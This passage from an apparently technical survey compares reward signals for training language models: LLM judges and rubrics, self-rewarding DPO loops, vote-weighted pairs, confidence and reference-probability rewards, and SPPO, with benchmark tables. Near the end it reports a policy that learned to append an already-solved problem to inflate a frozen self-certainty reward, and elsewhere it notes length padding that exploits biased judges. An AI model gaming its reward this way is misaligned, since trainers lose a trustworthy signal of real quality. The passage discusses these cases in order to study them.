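- a 1 or 0 for winning or losing a comparison with a response by GPT-4o

The table shows the average score on five benchmarks of chat, instruction following and creative writing. It also shows Llama's win rate on one of them, AlpacaEval, before and after adjusting for response length.

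| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, average | Llama win rate | Llama win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.3 | 54.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| Score alone | 35.8 | 63.0 | 38.9 | 35.0 |
| Score with rubric | 40.1 | 67.1 | 42.2 | 36.1 |
| Comparison with reference | 39.9 | 67.0 | 45.5 | 43.2 |

The rubric raised the average of both models by about four points, although the judge and the scale stayed the same. The rubric and the comparison performed almost equally well. Both used help from another strong model, so the results are better evidence for the value of giving a judge something to base its judgement on than for the relative merits of scores and comparisons. GPT-4o also judged all the benchmarks, which may have favoured the models trained to beat GPT-4o's own responses.

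The last two columns show how much a judge's bias toward longer answers can inflate a result. The rubric raised Llama's win rate by about ten points, but by only about four after adjusting for length. With the comparison, most of the gain remained. Qwen3-8B's gain with the rubric was larger after the adjustment, so rubrics do not always lead to padding.

A score also discards the judge's reasons. Huang, Cheng and colleagues' own method, GOLF, uses them. The policy writes improved responses to a prompt based on its failed ones and the judge's criticisms. If no response in the original group beat the reference, an improved version that does beat it replaces one of the failures, so that GRPO has a success to reinforce. GOLF also rewards the policy for good revisions. It averaged 50.2 with Llama and 69.3 with Qwen, compared with 39.9 and 67.0 for the comparison reward alone.

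### Turning scores into pairs

A self-rewarding language model produces scores but does not train on them directly. In the experiments by Yuan, Pang and colleagues, one round worked as follows:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts in the style of some human-written examples.
2. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. The policy scored each response out of five, three times over, and the training code averaged the scores.
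4. The highest-scoring response and the lowest-scoring one formed a pair. If their scores were equal, the code dropped the prompt.
5. DPO trained the policy on the pairs, and the new policy wrote and judged the responses in the next round.

Suppose the judge's average scores for four responses are 4.67, 4, 3.33 and 1. DPO receives the first response as preferred and the last as rejected. It would receive the same kind of pair if the averages were 4.67, 4.33, 4.33 and 4, because the pair records only which response scored higher. The pair leaves out the size of the difference and the two middle responses.

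Before the loop began, Yuan, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of judging, keeping only judging examples whose scores matched the order of human rankings. They then ran two rounds of DPO, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second. The win rate in the table is against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge. Agreement is the share of pairs that the model's scores put in the same order as human raters did.

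| Model | Win rate | Average response length | Agreement with human raters | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| After one round of DPO | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% | 57.7% |

In early 2024, the model's final win rate was higher than that of one GPT-4 version on the same leaderboard. The model also became a slightly better judge, although the DPO rounds added no new judging examples. Yuan, Pang and colleagues suggest that judging improved because it is a form of instruction following.

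Responses more than doubled in length over the same two rounds. Yuan, Pang and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the gain, since judges are known to rate longer responses more highly. Human assessors compared responses to 50 prompts and agreed with GPT-4 that each round had helped. These assessors were the paper's own authors, but they did not know which model had written each response. The training loop also used Claude 2, a model from another company, to compare versions of the policy and choose which one to keep.

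The wording of the scoring prompt may have encouraged some of these changes. A response earns the fourth point if it is written "from an AI Assistant's perspective" and is comprehensive and well organised, and the fifth if it is expert, engaging and insightful. None of the five criteria covers whether the content is true, so a fluent, confident and thorough answer with a mistake could score well. That may be one reason the method improved mathematics little, though Yuan, Pang and colleagues attribute this to the small share of reasoning tasks among their starting prompts.

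Yuan, Pang and colleagues also tested filtering with the same kind of judge. They added 11,254 responses with a perfect score of 5 to the human-written data and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. Against a model trained on the human data alone, it won 29% of comparisons and lost 30%. After one round of DPO on pairs, the model won 49.2% and lost 14.5% against the same opponent. The two methods also use different loss functions, so the gap may not come only from how they use the scores. Still, the results suggest that a judge may give its top mark too generously to pick out the best responses, yet be accurate enough to tell a good response from a poor one.

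Building preference pairs also depended on teaching the model to judge. When Yuan, Pang and colleagues left out the judging examples, the model often ignored the required format, and its valid scores were mostly 4. Many prompts therefore produced no usable pair, leaving only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. Training on these pairs still improved the policy, but by much less than when the judging examples were included.

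Later methods have tried to improve the model's judging as well as its writing. Meta-Rewarding, also from 2024, adds a step in which the model evaluates its own judgements. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) credits that step with better agreement in judging, but finds that self-rewarding methods still do poorly on mathematics. Its own method has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole.

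### Pairs based on votes

ScPO, a method from Prasad and colleagues, makes preference pairs for problems with a definite answer without asking the model for a score. It prefers a response that ends in the most frequent answer to one that ends in the least frequent. In later rounds, all eight rollouts may end in the same answer, which leaves no response to reject, so ScPO samples eight more at a higher temperature to find a different answer.

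ScPO's loss keeps some of the information that an ordinary preference pair discards. It multiplies the loss for each pair by

$$w=\frac{n^+-n^-}{k}$$

where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the votes for the preferred and rejected answers and $k$ is the number of rollouts. A pair with a seven-to-one vote counts twice as much as one with a four-to-one vote. A second term in the loss raises the probability of the preferred response directly.

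In the eight-rollout example, ScPO treats 12, which has four votes, as the preferred answer and 9, which has one, as the rejected answer, and gives the pair a weight of 3/8. Both answers are wrong. GRPO with the same vote would penalise all three responses that gave the correct answer, 15. ScPO leaves those responses out of the pair, but raising the probability of 12 can still lower the probability of 15.

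Prasad and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on GSM8K for two rounds with several reward signals. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a single answer and for a vote among eight answers.

| Training signal | Single answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2 | 51.8 |
| Pairs from a reward model | 50.1 | 61.3 |
| Filter based on votes | 56.7 | 62.6 |
| Pairs based on votes | 63.9 | 71.1 |
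| Pairs from an answer key | 64.3 | 72.6 |
| Answer key plus votes on generated problems | 66.6 | 74.8 |

Using the vote to rank answers worked better than using it to filter them, by about seven points for single answers. Ranking by vote also beat a reward model that had already trained on GSM8K's training problems, and came within half a point of using pairs built from the answer key. On the harder MATH problems, votes raised accuracy by only 5.3 points, from 14.5%, and beat the reward model by 1.6 points.

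These results look very different from those of Fang and colleagues, who found that pairs built from an answer key lowered accuracy on MATH-500. Prasad and colleagues started from a base model with much more room to improve, while Fang and colleagues used models already tuned to follow instructions. Neither experiment alone is enough to determine the benefit of pairs over a 0/1 reward.

ScPO's weights are one of several ways to account for the strength of a preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for training reward models on human labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' scores, one method replaces $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ with $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$, where the margin $m$ is larger for a stronger preference. Another multiplies the loss by the preference's strength,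 as ScPO does. A third treats the label as a probability, so that "significantly better" might mean a 95% chance of being better.

All three methods require someone to choose the numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn thresholds that divide the possible values of $\Delta$ into ranges, one for each label. Their reward models predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time. They outline how to adapt the method to DPO, but their experiments train reward models, not policies.

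### Scoring compared with ranking

A ranking doesn't show how much better one alternative is than another, but it may be more accurate than scores because the judge sees the alternatives side by side. Yu compared the accuracy of the two methods using two versions of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as judges. The judges read 2,046 descriptions of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. They scored each attempt from 0 to 10, compared attempts in pairs, or ranked whole groups. The true order came from the simulator's reward, and a tie counted as half right.

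| Judge | Scoring | Ranking a group | Comparing two | Tied pairs with scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Flash gave 731 of the descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs had equal scores. Its rankings tied only 2.7% of the time. When its scores differed, Flash was right about 61% of the time, so ties account for roughly half of its disadvantage when scoring. The stronger judge was better at ranking than the weaker one but worse at scoring.

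Landing a spacecraft is a control task, and Yu trained small networks for it, not language models. The accuracies also understate how well the judges did, because the simulator applied a condition they could not know about. Under the instructions, the lander had to come to rest on the pad, but the simulator gave no bonus if the engines were still firing slightly. Many of the judges' "errors" were therefore reasonable readings of the goal.

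Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, seem to find the opposite. They trained Llama models as judges with GRPO, using 22,000 pairs of responses, each built so that one response was better. For mathematics, the worse response had a wrong answer. For general requests, a model had written it in reply to a distorted version of the request. Some judges chose between the two responses, while others saw and scored one response at a time. The scoring judges earned a reward when the better response got the higher score, so nobody had to supply correct scores.

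The table shows the results on response pairs from benchmarks with checkable answers. A pairwise judge counts as consistently right only if it chooses the better response in both orders, and a scoring judge does if it gives the better response a higher score. The last column gives a pairwise judge's average accuracy over the two orders, and a scoring judge's accuracy with each tie counted as half.

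| Judge | Consistently right | Reversals or ties | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, 8B | 39.1% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| Pairwise with consistency reward, 8B | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| Scoring, 8B | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| Pairwise, 70B | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.6% |
| Scoring, 70B | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

Scoring has a large lead in the first column but almost no lead in the last. The pairwise judges often changed their verdict when the responses swapped places, and the strict measure gives no credit for such a pair. When ties and reversals get equal credit, the two formats are about equally accurate. The result is compatible with Yu's, because J1's scoring judges had been trained to give different scores to better and worse responses and rarely produced ties. An untrained judge is therefore likely to rank better than it scores, but training can remove most of the difference.

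The choice can also depend on how many judgements each method needs. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 judgements, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders. Scoring each response separately takes eight, and ranking the whole group takes one.

### Position bias and misleading tests

A judge that favours whichever response comes first makes many errors, but they don't necessarily push training in a consistent direction. Yu proves that if the order of presentation is independent of the responses, position bias adds noise but leaves the average update unchanged. Misranking responses of nearly equal quality also does little harm, because clearly different responses stay in the same order.

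Yu tested this by corrupting about 25% of the comparisons used to train the spacecraft's controller. The controller averaged 262 points with correct comparisons, 250 with position bias, and 258 when the errors fell on close comparisons, but only 70 when errors were equally likely on every comparison. A separate network predicted the outcome from the situation alone, and subtracting its prediction removed much of the noise and restored the score to 259. Showing the responses in random order is therefore a simple precaution for any loop that uses comparisons, and asking for a verdict in both orders also shows how often the judge changes its verdict.

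A bias towards length or a confident tone is more dangerous than a position bias, because it depends on the response itself, so its errors do not cancel. Some developers tell the judge to ignore such features. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), for example, prompts its judge to disregard the order and length of the responses and the names of the assistants. Such an instruction may reduce a bias, but developers can only confirm that it did by testing the judge, for example with responses that have been padded but not improved.

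A test can also leave out comparisons that the judge will have to make during training. Yu used a language model's rankings to train a controller to land a spacecraft, with the extra requirement that it finish on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge had picked the correct side in 98% of test pairs. Yet in the first experiment, every attempt crashed throughout all five runs. An untrained controller nearly always crashes, so the judge had to rank crashes, but the descriptions it read did not mention speed.

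After Yu added the speed and whether the legs had touched the ground, 99% of the attempts that avoided a crash finished on the left. Only 27% landed, versus 92% when an exact calculation supplied the comparisons. The judge still did no better than chance when comparing crashes of similar severity. For a language model, the equivalent precaution is to test the judge on responses from the untrained policy, including pairs of poor responses.

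### Judges that change and judges that stay fixed

A policy can learn to exploit a fixed judge, and the judge's limits can stop progress, as Simonds and colleagues suspected in the integration experiment. In a self-rewarding model, the judge changes with every update. It may improve, as it did for Yuan, Pang and colleagues, or it may start rewarding the policy's mistakes.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a case simple enough to calculate. The reward for a response is the log-probability that the current policy gives it, so the judge and the policy are the same thing. Suppose each round also applies a KL penalty with a weight of 1, measured from the current policy. The best new policy is then

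$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi_t(y\mid x)}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^2$$

After three rounds, the policy is proportional to the eighth power of the original. If the judge had stayed fixed at the original policy, the policy would be proportional only to the fourth power. In the eight-rollout example, treating each final answer as one response, three rounds raise the probability of the wrong answer, 12, from 50% to 76% with the fixed judge and to 91% with the changing one. An error shared by the policy and the judge can therefore grow quickly when nothing from outside corrects it. A judge that reads and assesses a response can use more information than the response's probability, so it need not produce the same result.

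A separately trained judge breaks this link, and it can be trained on tasks with exact checks even if the policy will later work on tasks without them. During training, Whitehouse and colleagues' judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck the responses. The 70B judge's accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs with checkable answers, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on human preferences, so getting better at spotting mistakes did little to help it predict what people like.

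Whitehouse and colleagues tested their judges on benchmarks but did not use the judges to train a policy. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy on such benchmarks may not predict how well a judge works in reinforcement learning. They also find that many reward models become less reliable when problem difficulty or response format changes. Training changes the policy's responses, so a judge that was accurate at the start needs retesting on the new ones.

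## Probabilities as rewards

A judge needs instructions, a scale and enough skill to apply them. A language model also produces numbers without being asked for a score, because it assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position. Methods use three kinds of probability as rewards. In the maths problem whose answer is 15, a method can reward a rollout for how confidently the policy wrote it, even if it ends in the wrong answer, 12. It can remove the final answer and reward the reasoning for how probable it makes 15. Or it can reward the rollout for its probability of beating another rollout in a comparison.

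Confidence requires no outside information, the probability of 15 requires an answer key, and the chance of winning requires a judge. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish between rewards that come from the model alone and those that depend on a reference.

### Confidence in the model's own output

Let $p_t$ be the policy's distribution over the next token at position $t$ of a response $y$, and let $V$ be the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Three common measures of confidence are

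$$r_{\text{seq}}=\sum_t \log p_t(y_t),\qquad r_{\text{ent}}=-\sum_t H(p_t),\qquad r_{\text{cert}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t)$$

The sequence log-probability $r_{\text{seq}}$ adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens that the policy chose. The entropy reward $r_{\text{ent}}$, where $H(p)=-\sum_j p(j)\log p(j)$, favours concentrated predictions. Self-certainty, $r_{\text{cert}}$, measures how far each prediction is from the uniform distribution $U$:

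$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p)=-\frac1V\sum_j\log\big(V\,p(j)\big)$$

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show that these measures can disagree.

| Next-token probabilities | Log-probability of the likeliest token | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.375, 0.125 | −0.69 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| 0.90, 0.099, 0.001 | −0.11 | 0.33 | 2.01 |

In the last two rows, the most likely token has the same probability and the entropy is similar, but self-certainty more than doubles. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends heavily on how little probability the policy gives to unlikely tokens.

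Rewards based on log-probability also depend on response length. A 100-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total log-probability of −10.5, while a 500-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.95 has a total of −25.6. The shorter response therefore scores higher on the sum, even though the longer one has the higher average per token. Using the average, however, also rewards padding a response with predictable text.

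#### Entropy minimisation

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 35,000 maths prompts and another on 25,000 coding prompts. They compared confidence rewards with a vote and with two algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, that used correct answers or program tests. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five maths and two coding benchmarks.

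| Training signal | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Correct answers or tests, GRPO | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| Correct answers or tests, RLOO | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Vote share | 40.7 | – |
| Direct entropy minimisation | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| Sequence log-probability reward | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| Token entropy reward | 42.9 | 27.0 |

Voting did not apply to the coding tasks because programs have no short final answer to count. On those tasks, confidence rewards came within about a point of RLOO. Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to stop each reinforcement learning run early, so the scores do not show how longer runs would have ended.

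The last three rows are closely related. By the chain rule for entropy, $r_{\text{seq}}$ and $r_{\text{ent}}$ have the same average, the negative entropy of the whole response. Its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{ent}}]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_{\text{ent}}\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{ent}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Direct minimisation follows the first part, which sharpens the prediction at each position. The token entropy reward follows the second, which makes the policy more likely to choose words that lead to confident predictions later. The sequence reward follows the sum of the two parts.

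#### Intuitor

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, which replaces the reward in GRPO with self-certainty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with seven rollouts per problem. For comparison, they also ran GRPO under the same settings with rewards from an answer key and with rewards from votes. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two maths and two coding benchmarks.

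| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

As a reward, self-certainty did slightly worse than the answer key in maths but much better in coding, which none of these runs had trained on. Zhao and colleagues attribute the coding result to a habit of reasoning at length before writing code. This habit is consistent with the second part of the gradient, since an explanation can make the code that follows more predictable. When they maximised self-certainty directly as a loss, the model collapsed.

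Much of the gain came very early. After ten steps, the self-certainty model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH-500, ahead of GRPO with the answer key at that point and slightly above its own final scores. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but most of that gain reflects learning to respond coherently, because it had at first answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense.

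*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports improvements in maths, logic and coding after about ten training steps on a single unlabelled example. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on decontaminated data, to rule out earlier exposure to the test questions. One example can hardly teach maths, logic and coding, so the training must have drawn on what the model had already learned.

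Confidence helps less where that knowledge is weaker. Agarwal and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's maths average from 19.6% to 25.6% with correct answers, but only to between 19.9% and 20.5% with the three entropy methods. On a task of predicting a person's values from their earlier statements, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 65.9% and reached at most 66.3%.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether a model can keep improving by raising its average self-certainty. Its alternative ranks the certainty values within each response, compares them with those of other responses to the same prompt, and converts the result to a binary reward.

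### The probability of a reference answer

Many questions in law, chemistry or history come with a known answer that a program cannot reliably match to a free-form response. The policy can still calculate how probable that answer is after its own reasoning. Write a rollout as reasoning $z$ followed by an answer $a$, and let $a^\star$ be the reference answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use this probability as the reward in a method called VeriFree:

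$$\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{a=a^\star\}\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average 0/1 reward for an exact match. If the policy has a 30% chance of writing 15 after a given line of reasoning, a sampled answer gets a reward of 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, whereas VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The two rewards have the same objective, but VeriFree's update is less noisy.

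For one rollout, before subtracting the group's average, the update is

$$\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)\big]$$

The first term reinforces the reasoning, and the second trains the model to write the reference answer after it. Because the probability multiplies both, poor reasoning has little influence. Some earlier methods gave the second term full weight in every rollout. If the reasoning counted seven apples and the reference answer was six, these methods still trained the model to write "six" after that reasoning.

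Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subject areas, the 8B model's score rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a separately trained model checked the answers. For the 1.7B model, both methods scored about 47%. The checker's reward also included penalties for format and answer length, so the source of the judgement was not the only difference between the methods.

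#### RLPR's average over tokens

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, extend the idea to longer answers. Their reward takes five steps to compute:

1. The policy writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The training code replaces that answer with the reference answer and leaves the reasoning as it is.
3. The policy reads the new text in a single pass, which gives a probability for each token of the reference answer.
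4. The code averages those probabilities.
5. It subtracts the average that the reference answer gets with no reasoning at all, and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1.

Averaging makes the reward less sensitive to a single unexpected word. Yu and colleagues give the example of a reference answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first probability were 0.05 instead, the product would rise fivefold, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, but the average would rise only from 0.54 to 0.55. When they replaced the average with a likelihood reward, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems, and from 56.5% to 34.2% on Minerva Math, leaving the model less accurate on both than it was before training.

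Averaging token probabilities can also hide a decisive mistake. If nine tokens of a ten-token answer each have a probability of 0.95 and the one that matters has 0.01, the average is still 0.86, while the product is 0.006.

Step 5 raised accuracy by about 2.5 points on the same two benchmarks. The score without reasoning is the same for every rollout of a prompt, so subtracting it alone doesn't change the differences between their rewards. In a group-relative method, the benefit must therefore come from the lower limit, which sets the reward to 0 when the reference answer is less likely with the reasoning than without it. Yu and colleagues also skipped prompts whose rewards varied little.

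Training with probability rewards on 77,000 non-mathematical prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven benchmarks from 40.9% to 53.6%. The average was 52.6% with rewards from a rule that matched answers, 52.0% for another group's model trained with a learned checker, and 49.4% in Yu and colleagues' rerun of VeriFree. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probability rewards had a larger lead over the rule, with an average of 42.3% against 38.5%.

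The reward still depends on the wording of one reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* notes that these methods give too little credit to correct paraphrases, and that scores for the same method differ between papers that grade answers differently. Zhou and colleagues added equivalent correct answers to the MATH training data, but this improved VeriFree only slightly.

#### Why products vanish for long answers

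Suppose better reasoning raises the probability of every token in the reference answer from 0.80 to 0.85. The effect on the reward depends on the answer's length:

| Length of answer | Product, before → after | Log-probability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 0.64 → 0.72 | −0.45 → −0.33 |
| 100 tokens | 0.0000000002 → 0.00000009 | −22.3 → −16.3 |

For the long answer, the product increases more than 400-fold, but both values are so close to zero that their difference provides almost no training signal. The log-probability increases by six. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would enlarge the differences between products, but the rollout with the highest product would then usually dominate the update.

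### Binary, probability and log-probability rewards compared

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tested these rewards on the same data with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000, had short answers that a program could check. NuminaProof, a collection of mathematical proofs, and Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with responses, had long answers and about 50,000 training examples each.

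All the runs in the next table used RLOO with 32 rollouts per prompt, except supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to write the answer without any reasoning. The table gives percentage accuracy when the model always picks its most probable next token.

| Reward | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
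| Binary | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| Average probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 39.2 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 |

On short answers, the choice of reward made little difference. The probability-based rewards usually scored slightly higher than the binary one, but most gaps were under two points and each result averaged only two runs.

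The differences were larger when the models sampled their answers at random, with models trained on log-probability rewards scoring 7 to 13 points below those trained on binary rewards. The log-probability models did much better on perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the reference answers (1 is perfect). Their perplexities were 1.6 to 2.3, against 8 to 35 with binary rewards and 6 to 15 with VeriFree's.

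A small example explains both results. Suppose 60% of problems have the answer 12 and the rest have the answer 15, and the policy cannot tell which are which. The average probability reward is highest if the policy always answers 12. The average log-probability reward is highest if the policy gives 12 a probability of 60% and 15 a probability of 40%. Picking the most probable answer is right 60% of the time under either policy. Sampling from the second policy is right only 52% of the time, since $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, but that policy never gives the true answer zero probability.

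The rewards gave clearly different results on long answers. No program could check these answers, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured perplexity, using four rollouts per prompt. Reasoning length is in tokens, including a few for formatting.

| | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, instructions | Qwen, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity before training | 3.62 | 3.27 | 3.85 | 4.04 |
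| Probability (VeriFree) | 3.62 | 3.27 | 4.84 | 3.66 |
| Average probability | 3.05 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 2.46 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Reasoning length before training | 474 | 226 | 134 | 84 |
| Reasoning length, log-probability | 9 | 5 | 14 | 17 |

The models learned nothing about proofs from the product reward, as expected from the arithmetic. The log-probability reward worked, but only as well as supervised fine-tuning, because the models almost stopped reasoning before they answered. Before training, longer reasoning tended to accompany a lower log-probability for the reference answer, which would have pushed the models towards shorter reasoning. On the short-answer problems, reasoning also became shorter at first but then lengthened again.

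Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to preserve the reasoning with a stronger KL penalty and with a penalty for short reasoning. Both kept the reasoning longer but made the results worse. Fine-tuning the model beforehand to write answers after its reasoning kept the length stable, but the final score only matched supervised fine-tuning. An earlier group used a related reward and beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers after training about ten times as long, so more compute might change the outcome. Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts one text, and a different proof could be just as good.

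*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) also compared binary and log-probability rewards on identical data, this time a mixture of maths and general questions. Both rewards raised scores on maths and science benchmarks from 28.8% to 31.5%. On general-knowledge benchmarks, scores rose from 31.2% to 36.4% with the log-probability reward and to 34.6% with the binary one.

### The probability of winning a comparison

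The probability in SPPO, or self-play preference optimisation, comes from a judge. As the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lays out the algorithm, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes $K$ responses to a prompt and the judge estimates how likely each one is to beat each of the others. Averaging these estimates gives a response's win rate against the policy, $\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)$. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), which introduced the method, derives it from an update that multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate:

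$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how strongly the policy reacts. Taking logarithms and replacing the normalising term with the constant $\eta/2$ turns the update into a regression, which minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\Big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^2$$

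In SPPO with $\eta=1$, a response that wins 90% of the time should become 1.49 times as probable, and one that wins 10% of the time should become 0.67 times as probable. For win rates of 55% and 45%, the factors are only 1.05 and 0.95. Given only the ranking, DPO would train on the same pair in both cases. SPPO sets a separate target for each response, so it pushes a winner's probability up, whereas DPO only widens the gap between winner and loser.

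Win rates can represent preferences that no single score can. If response A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, any scores for the three would contradict at least one result. When each margin is the same and the policy writes all three equally often, each has a win rate of one half and SPPO leaves their probabilities unchanged. In theory, the average of the policies over many rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. The proof assumes that the model can fit each update exactly.

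The size of an SPPO update is only as meaningful as the judge's probabilities. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that a win rate's distance from one half is uncalibrated, and adjusts that distance according to how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are.

### When a probability is more informative than pass or fail

A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration alone does not make confidence a useful reward for GRPO. A perfectly calibrated model could still give every rollout for a prompt the same confidence, and GRPO would then have nothing to learn from that prompt.

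The evidence on confidence mostly concerns differences across prompts. Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated correct from incorrect responses on MATH-500 better after training with Intuitor than after training with GRPO. They compared responses across the whole benchmark, so part of the separation could occur because models are both more confident and more accurate on easy problems.

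Yu and colleagues ran the more relevant test for rewards that use a reference answer. They had people mark eight responses to each of 50 general questions as right or wrong, then measured how often each reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one for the same question. The average token probability did so about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a trained checker and 61% for a matching rule, which often rejected correct answers in unfamiliar wording.

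A reference probability also helps when every rollout fails. Suppose four rollouts end in wrong answers, but the probability of the correct answer given their reasoning is 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. A binary reward would be 0 for all four, leaving GRPO with no training signal, whereas using the probabilities as rewards gives the last rollout an advantage of +1.67. This is useful if its reasoning is nearly right, but reasoning that merely mentions the correct number could earn the same reward. The benefit is less certain when there is a reliable checker. When Yu and colleagues added their reward to a rule-based one on maths data, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.8% on TheoremQA but fell from 50.0% to 49.0% on Minerva Math.

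A policy's confidence in its own output has no such link to the truth. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model to measure self-certainty, the policy learned to append a problem it had already solved to its answer. The predictable extra text raised the reward while accuracy fell. Scoring with the current policy prevented this in their runs. However, He and colleagues found that accuracy under confidence rewards eventually falls in long runs.

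### Rewards for stated confidence

With known answers, training can reward a model for being right and also for judging accurately how likely it is to be right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 alongside its answer. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. A correct answer earns 1 with full confidence and 0 with none, while a wrong answer earns −1 with full confidence and 0 with none. A plain binary reward treats a confident mistake and an admitted guess alike.

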